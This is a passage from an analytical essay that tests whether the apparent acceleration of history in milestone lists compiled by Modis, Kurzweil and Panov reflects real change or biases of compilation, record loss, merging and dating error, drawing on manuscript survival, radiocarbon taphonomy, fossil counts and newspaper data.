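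The geological figures are more extreme. One important event a century for 2 billion years would make 20 million events, but the list has about two dozen. Human forgetting cannot explain the missing events, because no humans were alive to remember them. Record loss and coarse resolution might explain some of the gap, but it would be odd if they continued the 1/*a* curve that forgetting produced for recent history. Merging is the most promising single cause, since a compiler can group both fossils and inventions into blocks of time that widen with age in the same way. Even so, it is not very plausible that equally important events occurred at a steady rate from the first complex cells to the Internet, and it is unclear what "equally important" would mean across that range.

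These figures apply only if bias explains the whole trend. If the true rate was three times higher in 1829 than in AD 29, an event from 1829 need only have been about three times as likely to be listed as one from AD 29.

### Does the convergence date move?

Comparing lists compiled at different times can help distinguish the two explanations. The convergence date should be later in later lists if it is an artifact of when they were compiled, but the same in all of them if it reflects history itself.

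Suppose milestones really do converge on 2000, each half as far from it as the one before, with milestones in 1200 BC, AD 400, 1200 and 1600. A compiler in 1500 with a perfect record would know the first three, which are 1,600 and 800 years apart. If the gaps keep halving, the next ones are 400, 200, 100 and so on, which add up to 800 years, so the projected convergence date is 2000. The biased compiler of 1500 in the earlier example got a convergence date of 1500. The biased list also had two entries from the preceding century, while the accurate list has none after 1200.

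If the bias includes a delay of *b* years, the predicted date still moves with the compiler's own date. With a delay of 29 years, a compiler working in 2000 would predict 2029, and one working in 1500 would predict 1529.

Kelly's point in The Technium that the singularity always falls at "now" was about real exponential growth, which looks equally steep from any point and has no fixed convergence date. So a moving convergence date does not by itself prove bias. But in exponential growth the gaps between milestones shrink by a fixed percentage per year, and Korotayev finds that an exponential curve fits Modis's list badly. Stronger evidence of bias would be lists compiled in different centuries whose gaps are all roughly proportional to the milestones' age, measured from each list's own compilation date.

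If a list compiled in 1500 had milestones crowding towards 1500, that would not show that history was steady. The milestones would crowd there even if events were really accelerating towards 2029, as long as the compiler favoured recent events under the 1/*a* rule.

The lists also need to be compiled centuries apart. Moving the convergence date from 2029 to 2055 changes the time remaining from AD 29 by only 1.3 percent, so the older milestones hardly constrain that date and the last few entries determine it. A single recent entry could account for a 26-year difference between lists compiled in 2000 and 2026.

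## Where do the recent milestones come from, and are the lists independent?

The last few entries of a milestone list largely determine its convergence date, so it matters who chose them. Korotayev's date of 2029 and several of Kurzweil's charts are based on a single compilation by Modis, who supplied almost all of its recent entries himself.

Modis (2002) explains in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that he started with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the choice could be biased, so he looked for lists that other people had compiled for other purposes. He found twelve, from sources as varied as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a biochemist's web page. He added a thirteenth of his own, partly because he felt that this research had prepared him well for the job, and partly because he needed data on the twentieth century, which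 he says only Sagan among the other twelve compilers had covered.

### Who listed the last 250 years?

The table shows where each list in his appendix stops, leaving out entries dated to the present itself.

| List | Dated entries | Latest event before the present | Years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl Sagan, Cosmic Calendar | 47 | Renaissance, voyages of discovery | 500 |
| American Museum of Natural History | 20 | Voyage of Columbus | 508 |
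| *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | 16 | Modern humans | 100,000 |
| University of Arizona website | 17 | Early humans | 2 million |
| Paul Boyer, biochemist | 23 | Modern understanding of nature | 100 |
| John Barrow and Joseph Silk, physicists | 23 | *Homo sapiens* | 100,000 |
| Jean Heidmann, *Cosmic Odyssey* | 12 | Copernicus, Galileo | 400 |
| UCLA symposium on the history of life | 18 | Humans | 2 million |
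| Phillip Tobias, palaeoanthropologist | 23 | Earliest writing | 5,000 |
| David Nelson, biochemist | 22 | Modern humans | 59,000 |
| Göran Burenhult (editor), *The First Humans* | 23 | Art | 35,000 |
| Donald Johanson and Blake Edgar, *From Lucy to Language* | 14 | *Homo sapiens* | 100,000 |
| Modis | 25 | Internet, human genome | 5 |

These entries add up to 283. The paper itself counts 302, so the appendix, at least as posted online, is missing a few.

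Eight of the thirteen lists contain no event later than the invention of writing. Most of their compilers were writing about earlier subjects, such as human origins, and had no reason to include later events. Three lists have an entry at age zero. Sagan's entry covers modern science and technology, but the encyclopaedia's is "Present" and the University of Arizona's is "Us", neither of which is an event.

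The museum's list reaches the modern era but shows no speed-up there. Its last three milestones are writing, the pyramids and Columbus, which Modis dates to 6,300, 4,600 and 508 years ago. The last gap is about 4,100 years, more than twice the 1,700-year gap before it.

Apart from the entries at zero, the thirteen lists contain only six dates from the last 250 years, and all six come from Modis. Four are on his own list: the industrial revolution, modern physics, DNA and the Internet, each grouped with other developments. The other two are on the list of Boyer, a Nobel laureate who sent Modis his milestones without dates. Modis dated Boyer's "human population explosion" to 200 years ago and his "remarkable understanding of nature" to 100 years ago.

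His choices are reasonable, and few historians would leave out the industrial revolution. But he used outside lists so that he couldn't be accused of picking the milestones himself, and those lists supplied almost none for the period that matters most to his forecast.

The crowding near the present comes from an analyst who wanted to know how fast the world is changing now and so needed recent milestones to measure. This differs somewhat from the recency bias that critics usually have in mind, because the outside compilers, if anything, under-listed recent centuries. A museum presenting the history of the universe, for example, has no need to measure the current pace of change.

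### How the recent entries fix the date

On Korotayev's curve, the convergence date falls about 2.05 gap-lengths after each milestone, so each gap gives a separate estimate of that date. The table lists these estimates, calculated from the ages he used, counted back from 2000.

| Milestone | Date | Years to next milestone | Implied convergence date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing | 2907 BC | 2,470 | 2166 |
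| Greek democracy, Buddha | 437 BC | 997 | 1611 |
| Zero, fall of Rome, Muslim conquests | 560 | 901 | 2411 |
| Renaissance, printing | 1461 | 314 | 2106 |
| Industrial revolution | 1775 | 125 | 2032 |
| Modern physics, car, aeroplane | 1900 | 50 | 2003 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 | 2042 |

The first four dates are spread over 800 years. The last three agree to within 40 years, and Modis supplied the dates at both ends of all three gaps. His recent entries are the reason the acceleration seems to point to the early twenty-first century rather than another time within several hundred years. Without them, the gaps would still shrink from billions of years to about a thousand.

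The error bars on these entries are also guesses. Where several lists contribute to a milestone, Modis takes the spread of their dates as its error. A milestone with only one entry has no spread, so he writes that he arbitrarily assigned the average error to these milestones, including the ones from the last 100 years. This matters for his main conclusion, that an S-curve is more likely than an exponential (70 percent confidence against 30), because the midpoint of his S-curve falls around 1990. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis admits that the uncertainties are too many to take these fits seriously.

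### One milestone per bucket

To merge the thirteen lists, Modis sorted the dates into widening time buckets, as he did again in his 2025 paper. He chose the buckets so that each would hold one cluster of dates, and used the peak of each cluster as the date of one of 28 "canonical" milestones.

Modis says his choice of buckets was not arbitrary, because the right ones became obvious when he plotted the dates on ordinary scales with buckets of different sizes. But dates scattered at random on a logarithmic scale also form clumps, and he does not report testing whether his clusters are tighter than chance. If the buckets widen further back in time, taking one milestone from each will produce gaps that shrink toward the present, almost regardless of which dates the buckets contain.

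Comparing two periods shows the effect. The thirteen lists have 37 entries between 620 million and 300 million years ago. The canonical series has one milestone there, at 430 million years ago, which combines the Cambrian explosion (a burst of new animal forms) with the first vertebrates, land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles. For the last 900 years, the lists have only 12 entries above age zero, but the canonical series has five milestones, or fewer than three entries per milestone.

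Some merging was necessary, because many of the 37 entries are different compilers' dates for the same event. But elsewhere in the paper, Modis treats several of the merged events as separate. He lists the Cambrian explosion and ten later events, including the arrival of plants on land, the first amphibians, the first birds and the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. He describes them as roughly equal in importance and evenly spaced, over almost 800 million years in which change was fast but fairly constant. The canonical series spreads the same eleven events over only four milestones, and the gaps after those milestones shrink from 220 million years to 26 million. If his description of the events is right, much of that shrinking comes from the merging.

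### Steady lists that accelerate when joined

Several of the outside lists show little or no acceleration within the period they cover. The UCLA symposium's list has invertebrates at 600 million years ago, fish at 500 million, land plants and animals at 400 million, coal swamps at 300 million, dinosaurs and birds at 200 million, and flowering plants at 100 million. These dates are evenly spaced, though clearly rounded. Johanson and Edgar's list includes fourteen early human and pre-human species over 4.3 million years. The gaps between them average about 330,000 years in both the older and newer halves of the list.

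Sagan's list is the most revealing because it covers the whole range. In his one-year calendar, a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. Fourteen of his entries run from 570 million to 41 million years ago and are on average 41 million years apart, or one a day. Another eleven run from 4,800 years ago to the present and are on average 480 years apart, or one a second. So more than half of his 47 entries belong to two evenly spaced runs, and the list shows no acceleration over the last 4,800 years.

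Modis noticed part of this. He complains that Sagan seems to report whatever happened in each unit of the calendar, which makes the list a poor guide to the real spacing of events. The criticism is fair, but it applies to evidence for acceleration as well as against it. Sagan's gaps drop from 41 million years to 480 years partly because he switched from days to seconds.

Pooling the lists has a similar effect. Entries are tens of millions of years apart in lists about the history of life, hundreds of thousands of years apart in lists about human origins, and centuries apart in lists about civilisation. The combined list accelerates even where each separate list is evenly spaced. The three lists about human origins supply 60 of the 283 entries, all from the last 60 million years, which is 0.4 percent of the time since the Big Bang on Modis's dates. As a result, the combined list includes the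 appearance of *Australopithecus anamensis*, an early relative of humans, alongside the first multicellular life.

A defender of acceleration could answer that the change of time scale between fields is itself the acceleration. Historians can use centuries because cities, alphabets and empires appeared within centuries of each other, and nothing comparable happened so quickly in the age of trilobites. I think this is the best reply available, but it relies on comparing importance across fields, which the specialists never did. Johanson and Edgar, for example, did not weigh a new species of *Australopithecus* against the Cambrian explosion. According to Modis, only he and Boyer drew up their lists to answer which 25 milestones were the most significant in the evolution of the universe.

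### Kurzweil's fifteen lists

The standard defence against the charge of biased selection is that different compilers' lists agree. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) charts his own milestones, then writes that the straight line "does not depend on my particular selection of events". To support this, he plots fifteen lists together and finds the same smooth acceleration. He expects the combined line to be thick because compilers date the same event differently, and he treats the thickness as statistical noise. These dates can differ widely. In Modis's appendix, Heidmann's list dates the invention of writing to 40,000 years ago, about eight times as long ago as Tobias's list does.

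The fifteen lists are Modis's thirteen, one by Richard Coren that Modis had analysed separately, and the canonical series from a later article by Modis. Modis objected to this use of his data. The canonical series is an average of thirteen of the other lists, so it adds no evidence. Modis's own list and Boyer's were "heavily biased" by the other twelve, because he had studied those before choosing his milestones and dating Boyer's. The appendix shows signs of this, as Boyer's list gives the same dates as Sagan's for the first humans (2.6 million years ago) and the widespread use of stone tools (1.7 million years ago). Modis added that only Sagan's list covered the whole range with dates.

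He also accused Kurzweil of boasting about fifteen independent sources. In the passage that introduces the chart, Kurzweil calls the lists "different", which they are, but his argument depends on their being independent.

Modis later put the number of independent lists at twelve. Some of these are still connected, since Tobias's list and the UCLA symposium's come from the same volume. Only one of the twelve, Coren's, has a dated event between 1750 and the present. The last three of its 13 transitions are writing, printing (1445) and digital computing (1945). The gap between them shrinks from more than 3,000 years to 500, so one outside list supports an acceleration into the twentieth century, although it omits the industrial revolution.

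Some of the agreement also comes from how Modis prepared the data. Before comparing the lists, he rescaled them so that any two covering the same period would show the same total change over it. He reasoned, sensibly, that a compiler who names more events for a period must be including smaller ones. But the rescaling guaranteed that the lists would lie at about the same height on his graph, so only the agreement in their slopes is informative.

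In a reply printed with Modis's 2012 chapter, Kurzweil defended his views on exponential growth at length but did not discuss the lists.

### Panov's separate series

Panov's list is the strongest evidence from agreement, because he had not seen Modis's. Korotayev says he had serious doubts about both men's work, including their choice of milestones and many of their dates. He began to take their work seriously only when he fitted the same curve to both lists and got convergence dates two years apart.

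Korotayev supports the claim that the lists are independent by comparing their sources. Modis worked entirely from Western publications in English. Panov's original Russian article cites 30 works, of which 18 are by Russian scientists, nine are Western works in Russian translation, and three are in English. The two bibliographies share no works. Korotayev relied on the Russian version because Panov's later English version cites the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis had also used.

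Korotayev argues that the two lists are very different. Modis's list has 27 milestones in the version he used, and Panov's has 20. Only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date in both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, where Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, Korotayev finds the correlation between the lists "really weak". He reasons that if two such different lists follow nearly the same curve, the curve probably describes something real.

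But the lists have more in common than this suggests. The table compares them for the last 40,000 years, using the midpoint where Panov gives a range.

| Milestone | Modis (years before 2000) | Panov (years before 2000) |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 35,800 | 40,000 |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 10,500 |
| Writing, early states | 4,907 | 5,500 |
| Buddha, Greek thought | 2,437 | 2,650 |
| Fall of Rome, spread of Islam | 1,440 | 1,485 |
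| Printing, start of the modern era | 539 | 500 |
| Steam power | 225 | 165 |
| DNA and the transistor (Modis), information economy (Panov) | 50 | 50 |
| Internet (Modis), Soviet collapse and global information networks (Panov) | 5 | 9 |

Every milestone of Panov's in this period has a counterpart in Modis's list, which adds only techniques for starting fire and the modern physics of around 1900. Even where Korotayev finds little correlation, six of Panov's seven milestones have a recognisable counterpart, including the extinction of the dinosaurs, the first stone tools and the use of fire. The dates often differ. The use of fire, for example, is placed at 325,000 years ago in one list and 650,000 in the other. Over the whole series, only Panov's Acheulean period, marked by a style of stone tool, has no clear match.

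This overlap may mean that both men recognised the events that mattered most, or that both learned the same outline of history. Russian and Western textbooks alike divide the past into a Neolithic revolution, antiquity, the Middle Ages and the modern era. Both lists include the fall of Rome as a turning point, though it is less obvious that it was one for China or the Americas.

The differences between the lists also help Korotayev less than he thinks. If each list contained the most important events in history, the lists should name the same ones. Where they name different events but keep similar spacing, the spacing may come from the compilers. For 1950, for example, Modis chose DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, while Panov chose the shift of employment in industrial countries towards information and services. The middle of the century may have been unusually eventful, or perhaps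 anyone writing around 2000 would have found something to put there.

Panov's list is independent of Modis, but not of the idea that history is accelerating. In *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (2005), Panov says there is no exact method for selecting such milestones and offers his list as a hypothesis. For human history, he follows the periods used by the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergei Kapitza. As he notes, Diakonov had already argued that history was accelerating towards a singularity in the near future, and Kapitza had proposed that each period was 2.5 to 3 times shorter than the one before. Panov's own estimate of this ratio was 2.67.

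This also complicates the supporting evidence from population growth. Korotayev cites Alexey Fomin's calculations that the world's population grew about 2.8-fold between successive milestones in the human part of Panov's list, close to the factor by which the gaps shrink. He takes this as a sign that population growth and the pace of change are parts of one process. He may be right, but Kapitza's periods come from a paper on the theory of world population growth. If Kapitza had population in mind when he chose them, some of the match would be unsurprising.

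### How close is the agreement?

The two-year difference between 2027 and 2029 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either date. Panov's own fit to his list gave 2004, plus or minus 15 years. Korotayev got 2027 from essentially the same milestones with a different method. He also mentions a calculation Sergey Grinchenko published in 2001, which used a different series and method and gave 1981.

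Panov allows that any of his milestones could move by up to 30 percent of its age, which is about 15 years for the 1950 milestone. On Korotayev's curve, the gap from 1950 to Panov's final milestone in 1991 implies convergence in 2027. Moving the 1950 milestone to 1935 would change this to 2041, and moving it to 1965 would change it to 2014. Korotayev warns against taking the matching dates too seriously and attributes their closeness largely to coincidence. He is more impressed that both lists follow a curve of the same shape.

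The lists' similar shape makes it less likely that the pattern is a personal quirk of Modis or Kurzweil, because another compiler who used different sources in a different language would be unlikely to share that quirk. But a bias that contemporaries share, like the one Schmidhuber suspected in Kurzweil's historians, would appear in both compilers' work.

Suppose twelve compilers each misjudge the pace of change in some period by about 30 percent, some too high and some too low. If their errors are independent, averaging the lists reduces the typical error to about 9 percent. But if all twelve are also four times as likely to list an event from 200 years ago as an equally important one from 2,000 years ago, the average will favour the recent event by the same factor of four, and adding more lists with the same bias will not reduce it.

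Modis and Panov worked in different countries and languages and used different sources, but they presented their lists about a year apart. An event from AD 500 was roughly 1,500 years old for both, and the industrial revolution was about two centuries old. A bias that depends on an event's age would therefore have given them nearly the same convergence date.

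## How much of the older record has been lost or blurred?

Record loss is the easiest to measure of the biases that grow with an event's age. Literary historians, archaeologists and palaeontologists have all estimated how much of their evidence has disappeared, and their results give some idea of how much such losses could distort a milestone list.

### Lost books

Parchment is tough, and later owners of medieval books often cut them up to reuse it. Binders strengthened the spines of new books with strips of old ones, and a piece of one Norse manuscript was used to stiffen a bishop's mitre. Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, estimated how many medieval tales of heroes and knights have been lost completely. According to Scientific American's *How Much Medieval Literature Has Been Lost?*, the project began when Karsdorp compared the problem to tracking living species.

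A biologist who sees many species exactly once has probably missed many others. If almost every species turned up several times, few are left to find. Kestemont and colleagues treat each story as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting. The method's estimate of the number of unseen species is

(species seen once)² / (2 × species seen twice).

Of the 799 stories counted in six languages, 326 survive in one manuscript and 143 in two. The formula gives about 372 lost stories, for an original total of about 1,170. So about 68 percent of the stories survive, give or take about five points. An extension of the method suggests that only 9 percent of the manuscripts survive, or 3,648 out of about 40,600.

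| Language | Known stories | Share of stories surviving | Share of manuscripts surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69 | 39% | 5% |
| Dutch | 75 | 49% | 8% |
| French | 222 | 54% | 5% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 77% | 17% |
| German | 128 | 79% | 15% |
| Irish | 188 | 81% | 19% |

The true losses may be larger, because the formula gives a minimum for the number of unseen species. Applying it to each language separately and adding the results gives about 1,290 original stories, of which 62 percent survive. The manuscript figure has some outside support from historians who had compared medieval library catalogues with surviving books and estimated that about 7 percent of ordinary manuscripts from the Holy Roman Empire survive.

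Most stories survived even though most manuscripts did not, because scribes had copied many of the stories repeatedly. If each manuscript independently has a 9 percent chance of surviving, a story with ten copies has a 61 percent chance, and one with fifty copies has a 99 percent chance. Kestemont and colleagues think French lost nearly half its stories partly because it had a few very popular works and many rare ones, while Irish and Icelandic scribes had spread their copies more evenly.

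These estimates pool manuscripts from about 600 to 1450, so they do not show how losses increase with age. For a milestone list, that matters more than the overall loss, because losing the same share of every period would not make the gaps between milestones shrink towards the present.

### Volcanoes and vanished sites

Archaeologists who estimate past populations from radiocarbon dates have tried to measure how losses increase with age. *Landscape Taphonomy Predictably Complicates Demographic Reconstruction* (Contreras and Codding, 2023) describes the usual correction, which Todd Surovell and colleagues published in 2009. It compares volcanic deposits on land, which erode or are buried by later sediment, with the chemical traces that eruptions leave in polar ice, which are not affected by those processes. If the land record thins out with age faster than the ice record, the difference is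 a measure of loss.

Huybers and Langmuir (2009) assembled a land record of 5,352 dated volcanic events from the last 40,000 years and found a marked bias towards recent ones. But a count on land alone cannot show whether older deposits have vanished or there were fewer eruptions. Wolff (2023), in *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, notes that changes in sea level, for example, may have affected the real rate. Ice cores provide independent evidence of past eruptions, a kind of check that milestone lists lack.

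The curve that Surovell and colleagues fitted is

*n* = 5.726 × 10⁶ × (*t* + 2176.4)^−1.3925,

where *t* is age in years and *n* is the relative number of deposits expected to remain. Bluhm and Surovell (2018), in *Validation of a global model of taphonomic bias using geologic radiocarbon ages*, later fitted a second curve to dates from non-volcanic deposits. It has a power of 1.198 and an added constant of about 1,021 years. Their dataset contains 2,421 usable dates, according to R Documentation's *Radiocarbon dataset from Bluhm and Surovell 2018*. The table shows what each curve implies, taking brand-new deposits as 100 percent.

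| Age in years | Remaining (volcanic curve) | Remaining (non-volcanic curve) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 59% | 44% |
| 5,000 | 19% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 6% |
| 40,000 | 1.6% | 1.2% |

Archaeologists correct a count by dividing it by the curve's value for that age. RDocumentation's *transformSPD* describes a widely used program that does this by default. Suppose a survey finds 100 sites that are 1,000 years old and 50 that are 5,000 years old. Dividing by the curve's values for those ages, 59 percent and 19 percent, gives 169 and 263, so the older period now appears to have had 56 percent more sites. With the non-volcanic curve, it would appear to have had 85 percent more.

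The next table compares these losses with the bias needed to explain Modis's older list. It uses Korotayev's curve for that list and assumes that important events really came at a steady rate. For each period, it shows how much the chance of being listed would have to fall and how much the chance of survival falls on the two loss curves.

| Going back from | Fall needed | Volcanic curve | Non-volcanic curve |
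|---|---|---|---|
| 1829 to AD 29 | 10 times | 2.2 times | 3.1 times |
| AD 29 to 8000 BC | 5 times | 4.5 times | 4.8 times |
| 8000 BC to 38,000 BC | 4 times | 5.7 times | 4.9 times |

Before AD 29, the loss curves match the list surprisingly closely. If milestones disappeared as easily as patches of sediment, which is uncertain, record loss could explain most of the shrinking in the gaps between milestones from 38,000 BC to the first century without any real acceleration. It could not explain the shrinking over the last two thousand years, when the loss curves are much too flat to account for it.

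### Problems with a single curve

Contreras and Codding object to Surovell and colleagues' global curve mainly because losses differ from place to place. A river can bury or wash away sites in its valley while sites on higher ground stay exposed. They simulated archaeological records using the ages of landforms in California's Coso Basin, and found that corrections based on local landforms were more accurate than either the global curve or no correction. Surovell and colleagues offered their curve only as a first approximation, but many later researchers cite it without showing that it suits their region.

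Some researchers deal with this by analyzing both corrected and uncorrected data. *Climate and demography drive 7000 years of dietary change*, a study of the Central Andes, does so throughout and reports that the two generally agreed in earlier work in the region. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* also uses both, and calls the correction the best available but not universally accepted.

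Researchers' choices can create the opposite bias. Archaeologists have other ways to date recent sites, so they may take fewer radiocarbon samples from them. In one simulation, Contreras and Codding halve the chance of sampling anything from the last thousand years. A collection of radiocarbon dates can therefore under-represent the recent past even though more of it survives.

Correcting for lost material does not always remove a rise. Marwick (2009), in *An interpretation of late Holocene archaeological evidence from the Hamersley Plateau*, concluded that the loss of older material was the main influence on the growing number of dates from the last few thousand years in part of Western Australia. But Kelly, Mackie and Kandel (2024), in *Rapid Increase in Production of Symbolic Artifacts after 45,000 Years Ago*, corrected the record of early symbolic objects for loss and found that the rapid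 increase remained. This matters for milestone lists because several have an entry for art or modern behaviour at around that time.

### Living species and the fossil record

Palaeontologists' counts of genera (groups of related species) would favour recent times even if older fossils did not decay. They usually count a genus as present from its first known appearance to its last. Suppose two genera of clams both left fossils 60 million and 30 million years ago, and no others have been found. One died out 10 million years ago and the other is still alive. Palaeontologists will count the living genus for the full 60 million years, because biologists have found it in today's oceans. They will stop counting the extinct one 30 million years ago, which is 20 million years too early.

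The number of genera will therefore seem to rise towards the present. The palaeontologist David Raup named this effect the Pull of the Recent in the 1970s. By later estimates, it accounts for up to half of the apparent increase in marine animal genera over the last 66 million years.

In 2003, five palaeontologists tested this on bivalves, the group that includes clams and mussels. Of the 958 living genera and subgenera with a fossil record, they found 906 in rocks from the last five million years or so. The other 52, about 5 percent, counted as part of the recent record only because they are alive today, so leaving out living specimens barely changed the rise in diversity.

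In an earlier version of the data, the figure for bivalves was about 47 percent. Much of the difference arose because older researchers had assigned many fossils to broad genera that biologists have since divided, so some living genera seemed to have no recent fossils. Reclassifying the fossils and checking more of the literature filled most of the gaps.

The 2003 researchers also considered whether the last five million years are unusually well preserved. They compared them with a period of similar length at the end of the Cretaceous, about 70 million years ago. Of 135 bivalve groups known from both before and after that period, about 13 percent were missing from the period itself. That is more than 5 percent, but not nearly enough to account for the rise in diversity.

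Bivalves have hard shells and an excellent fossil record, so the result may not apply to soft-bodied animals. Critics of milestone lists still have reason to be cautious, because the Pull of the Recent is a real bias that had seemed large enough to explain much of the trend, yet its effect on the bivalve record turned out to be small.

### Why short intervals look faster

A river might deposit a metre of mud during a one-day flood and then nothing for a century. The measured rate of accumulation is 365 metres a year over the day, but one centimetre a year over the century. Longer intervals include more quiet periods, and sometimes erosion, so measured sedimentation rates fall as the interval lengthens. The geologist Peter Sadler documented this in 1981.

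In 1983, Philip Gingerich described a similar pattern in evolution, in which animals seem to evolve much faster over decades than over millions of years. One explanation, described in Frozen Evolution's *Evolutionary rates measured over shorter periods*, is that evolution often changes direction. If a species grows larger for a thousand years and smaller for the next thousand, the two changes cancel out over the full two thousand years.

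Another explanation is the arithmetic problem mentioned earlier, that researchers plot each rate against the length of time used to calculate it. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, show how strong the effect can be. If the amount of change is unrelated to the length of the interval, an interval ten times as long will give a rate one tenth as high. On a log-log graph, this is a line with a slope of −1.

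One reanalysis covered six published datasets. In the largest, with 5,392 records of changes in vertebrate body size, the slope was −1.019. Another dataset, mostly of fish, covered changes within a single generation, which cannot be evolution from one generation to the next. Its slope was −0.83, statistically indistinguishable from −1. But for fossil lineages the slope was only −0.24, which suggests that diversity did build up over time.

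De Lisle and Svensson report that variation in interval length explains 99.5 percent of the differences between the six datasets. But leaving out one dataset, on body size, lowers this to 39 percent. Their algebra and simulations are stronger evidence. In one simulation, traits drifted at random at a constant underlying rate, and the measured rates still fell as the interval lengthened.

O'Meara and Beaulieu attribute most of the pattern to noise. If the difference between two bone measurements is wrong by one millimetre, the error adds a false change of 0.1 millimetres a year over ten years, but almost nothing a year over a million years. Dividing the same error by a shorter interval makes it look like rapid evolution. This can explain why the shuffling described earlier left the pattern in their data almost intact. In a dataset of genetic mutations, however, the shuffled data explained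 substantially less of the variation than the real data did.

Noise alone can produce the pattern, but De Lisle and Svensson's simulation shows that it can also arise without measurement error. O'Meara and Beaulieu recommend comparing intervals of equal length. They cite a study of bird extinctions that used 100-year windows and did not find the highest rate in the present.

The same method can be applied to Modis's 2026 table by dividing the years before 2026 into 1,000-year windows. The most recent window contains six milestones, the next two contain one each, and the two before those contain none. The speed-up in the table therefore does not come only from comparing long gaps with short ones. However, equal windows do not correct for lost records or for how the compiler chose the entries.

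### Blurred dates

Even when evidence survives, its date may be too imprecise to separate one event from the next. *Reply to: Accurate population proxies do not exist between 11.7 and 15 ka in North America* gives an example from the Clovis culture, which appeared in North America about 13,000 years ago. The culture lasted only a few centuries, and most radiocarbon dates from that time are uncertain by centuries, so it may be impossible to show convincingly that large mammals began to decline just as Clovis people arrived.

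For more recent events, much smaller errors matter. *Evidence for magmatic carbon bias in 14C dating* shows that carbon from volcanoes can contaminate the samples used to date eruptions. According to the paper, a 50-year error in the date of one fourteenth-century eruption would significantly change the interpretation of when Polynesians settled New Zealand.

Ice core dates also become less certain with depth. In *The Greenland Ice Sheet Project 2 depth-age scale*, Meese, Gow and colleagues (1997) dated a Greenland core partly by counting its layers. They estimated errors of 1 to 10 percent in the top 2,500 metres and an average of 20 percent in the next 300 metres, where the ice is up to 110,000 years old.

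A dating error that is a fixed share of an event's age merges events as the widening blocks of time described earlier do. If every date has a standard error of 10 percent, which Huybers and Langmuir assume for eruptions with no reported uncertainty, two events must be about 28 percent of their age apart for a researcher to be reasonably confident that they happened at different times. At 10,000 years ago, that is 2,800 years. If people had invented three important tools within a decade back then, archaeologists would probably find them together and describe them as one new toolkit. We know the exact order of the first nuclear chain reaction, the transistor and the discovery of DNA's structure, which also came within about a decade.

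Dating error is probably too small to explain the whole pattern. Most gaps in Modis's table are around half the earlier event's age, and errors would have to be about 18 percent to make events that far apart hard to separate. Huybers and Langmuir call even 10 percent large compared with most dating uncertainties. Archaeologists can also often tell which of two layers is older without knowing the exact age of either.

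### Losing a site and losing a turning point

The loss curves closely match Modis's list before AD 29 only if a milestone can disappear as easily as a single deposit. Farming would be harder to lose, because early farmers lived in many places over thousands of years and left behind grain, animal bones, tools and houses. If 1,000 early farming villages each had only a 1 percent chance of leaving remains that archaeologists would find, and the losses were independent, the chance of finding remains from none of them would be about 1 in 23,000.

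A single cause can remove many sites from the record at once. Rising seas covered many ancient coastlines, and a way of life confined to those coasts could have disappeared from the record. But a change that spread across several continents would be very hard to lose this way. Lost evidence is more likely to hide the steps that led to farming, or blur their dates, than to hide farming itself.

Some important changes leave few traces even when they spread everywhere. Speech does not fossilise, and early boats, ropes and clothing usually rot. Researchers must infer many of these changes from the objects that last. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* lists some of the abilities they have inferred from the spread of sophisticated objects between 70,000 and 50,000 years ago, including full language, long-range planning, abstract thought and better working memory.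 If all of these abilities developed, they may have done so tens of thousands of years apart, but a compiler who relies on the objects will probably list them as one milestone.

The oldest surviving example of something is also probably not the first, so lists may date the "earliest" example too late. Scientific American reports that archaeologists found pigments, presumably for body paint, at a South African site dating back as far as 164,000 years. Modis's 2026 table has the earliest rock art at 40,000 years ago. If a compiler replaced rock art with body paint, the gaps between entries from *Homo sapiens* to the first cities would no longer shrink steadily. They would be about 136,000, 64,000 and 90,000 years, instead of 200,000, 60,000 and 30,000.

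Record loss is a weaker explanation for the period from 8000 BC to 1829, when a steady rate of milestones would require about 93 that Modis does not list. A change as large as the industrial revolution would have altered settlements, tools or diets across whole regions, and archaeologists would probably have found some sign of it. Changes in law, belief or mathematics would be easier to miss, especially in societies without writing.

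## How quickly do societies forget past events?

Record loss is too slow to explain why the gaps in Modis's list shrink over the last two thousand years. If a bias explains that part of the trend, it is probably one of attention, in which compilers know about older events but think of them less often or give them less space. Schmidhuber's conjecture about memory in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* is in effect that attention falls as 1/age. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have measured attention to the past for other reasons, and their results provide a way to test his conjecture.

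### Years mentioned in newspapers

*On forgetting the historical past* (Pollmann, 1998) counted how often newspapers mention particular calendar years. It covered the 1994 issues of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and the *International Herald Tribune*, and about a year of the Dutch *NRC Handelsblad*. Together, the three newspapers mentioned years between 1200 and 1993 about 160,000 times.

He then fitted eleven types of curve to the counts. The best fit was *y* = *c*₀ + *c*₁/*x*, where *y* is the number of mentions, *x* is the distance in years from 1994, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants whose values he does not report. For years since 1930, for which he added French, British and Spanish papers, the curve accounted for 91.5 percent (*Le Monde*) to 98.6 percent (*El Mundo*) of the variation. For the whole period since 1200, using ten-year averages, it accounted for about 96 percent.

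These figures mostly reflect the last few decades, where the counts vary most. Years with no mentions give a rough check on earlier centuries. If the German paper's 73,423 mentions had followed 1/age exactly, 1557 would have had about 23, but it had none. Likewise, the *Herald Tribune* should have mentioned 1807 about 17 times and the Dutch paper should have mentioned 1717 about 32 times, but neither did. Mentions cluster on round numbers and famous dates, so an uneventful year can fall well below the average. Even so, these three misses suggest that attention to earlier centuries falls faster than 1/age. Part of this faster decline may come from the counting method, since Pollmann left out phrases like "the 1860s", and writers often date older events by decade or century.

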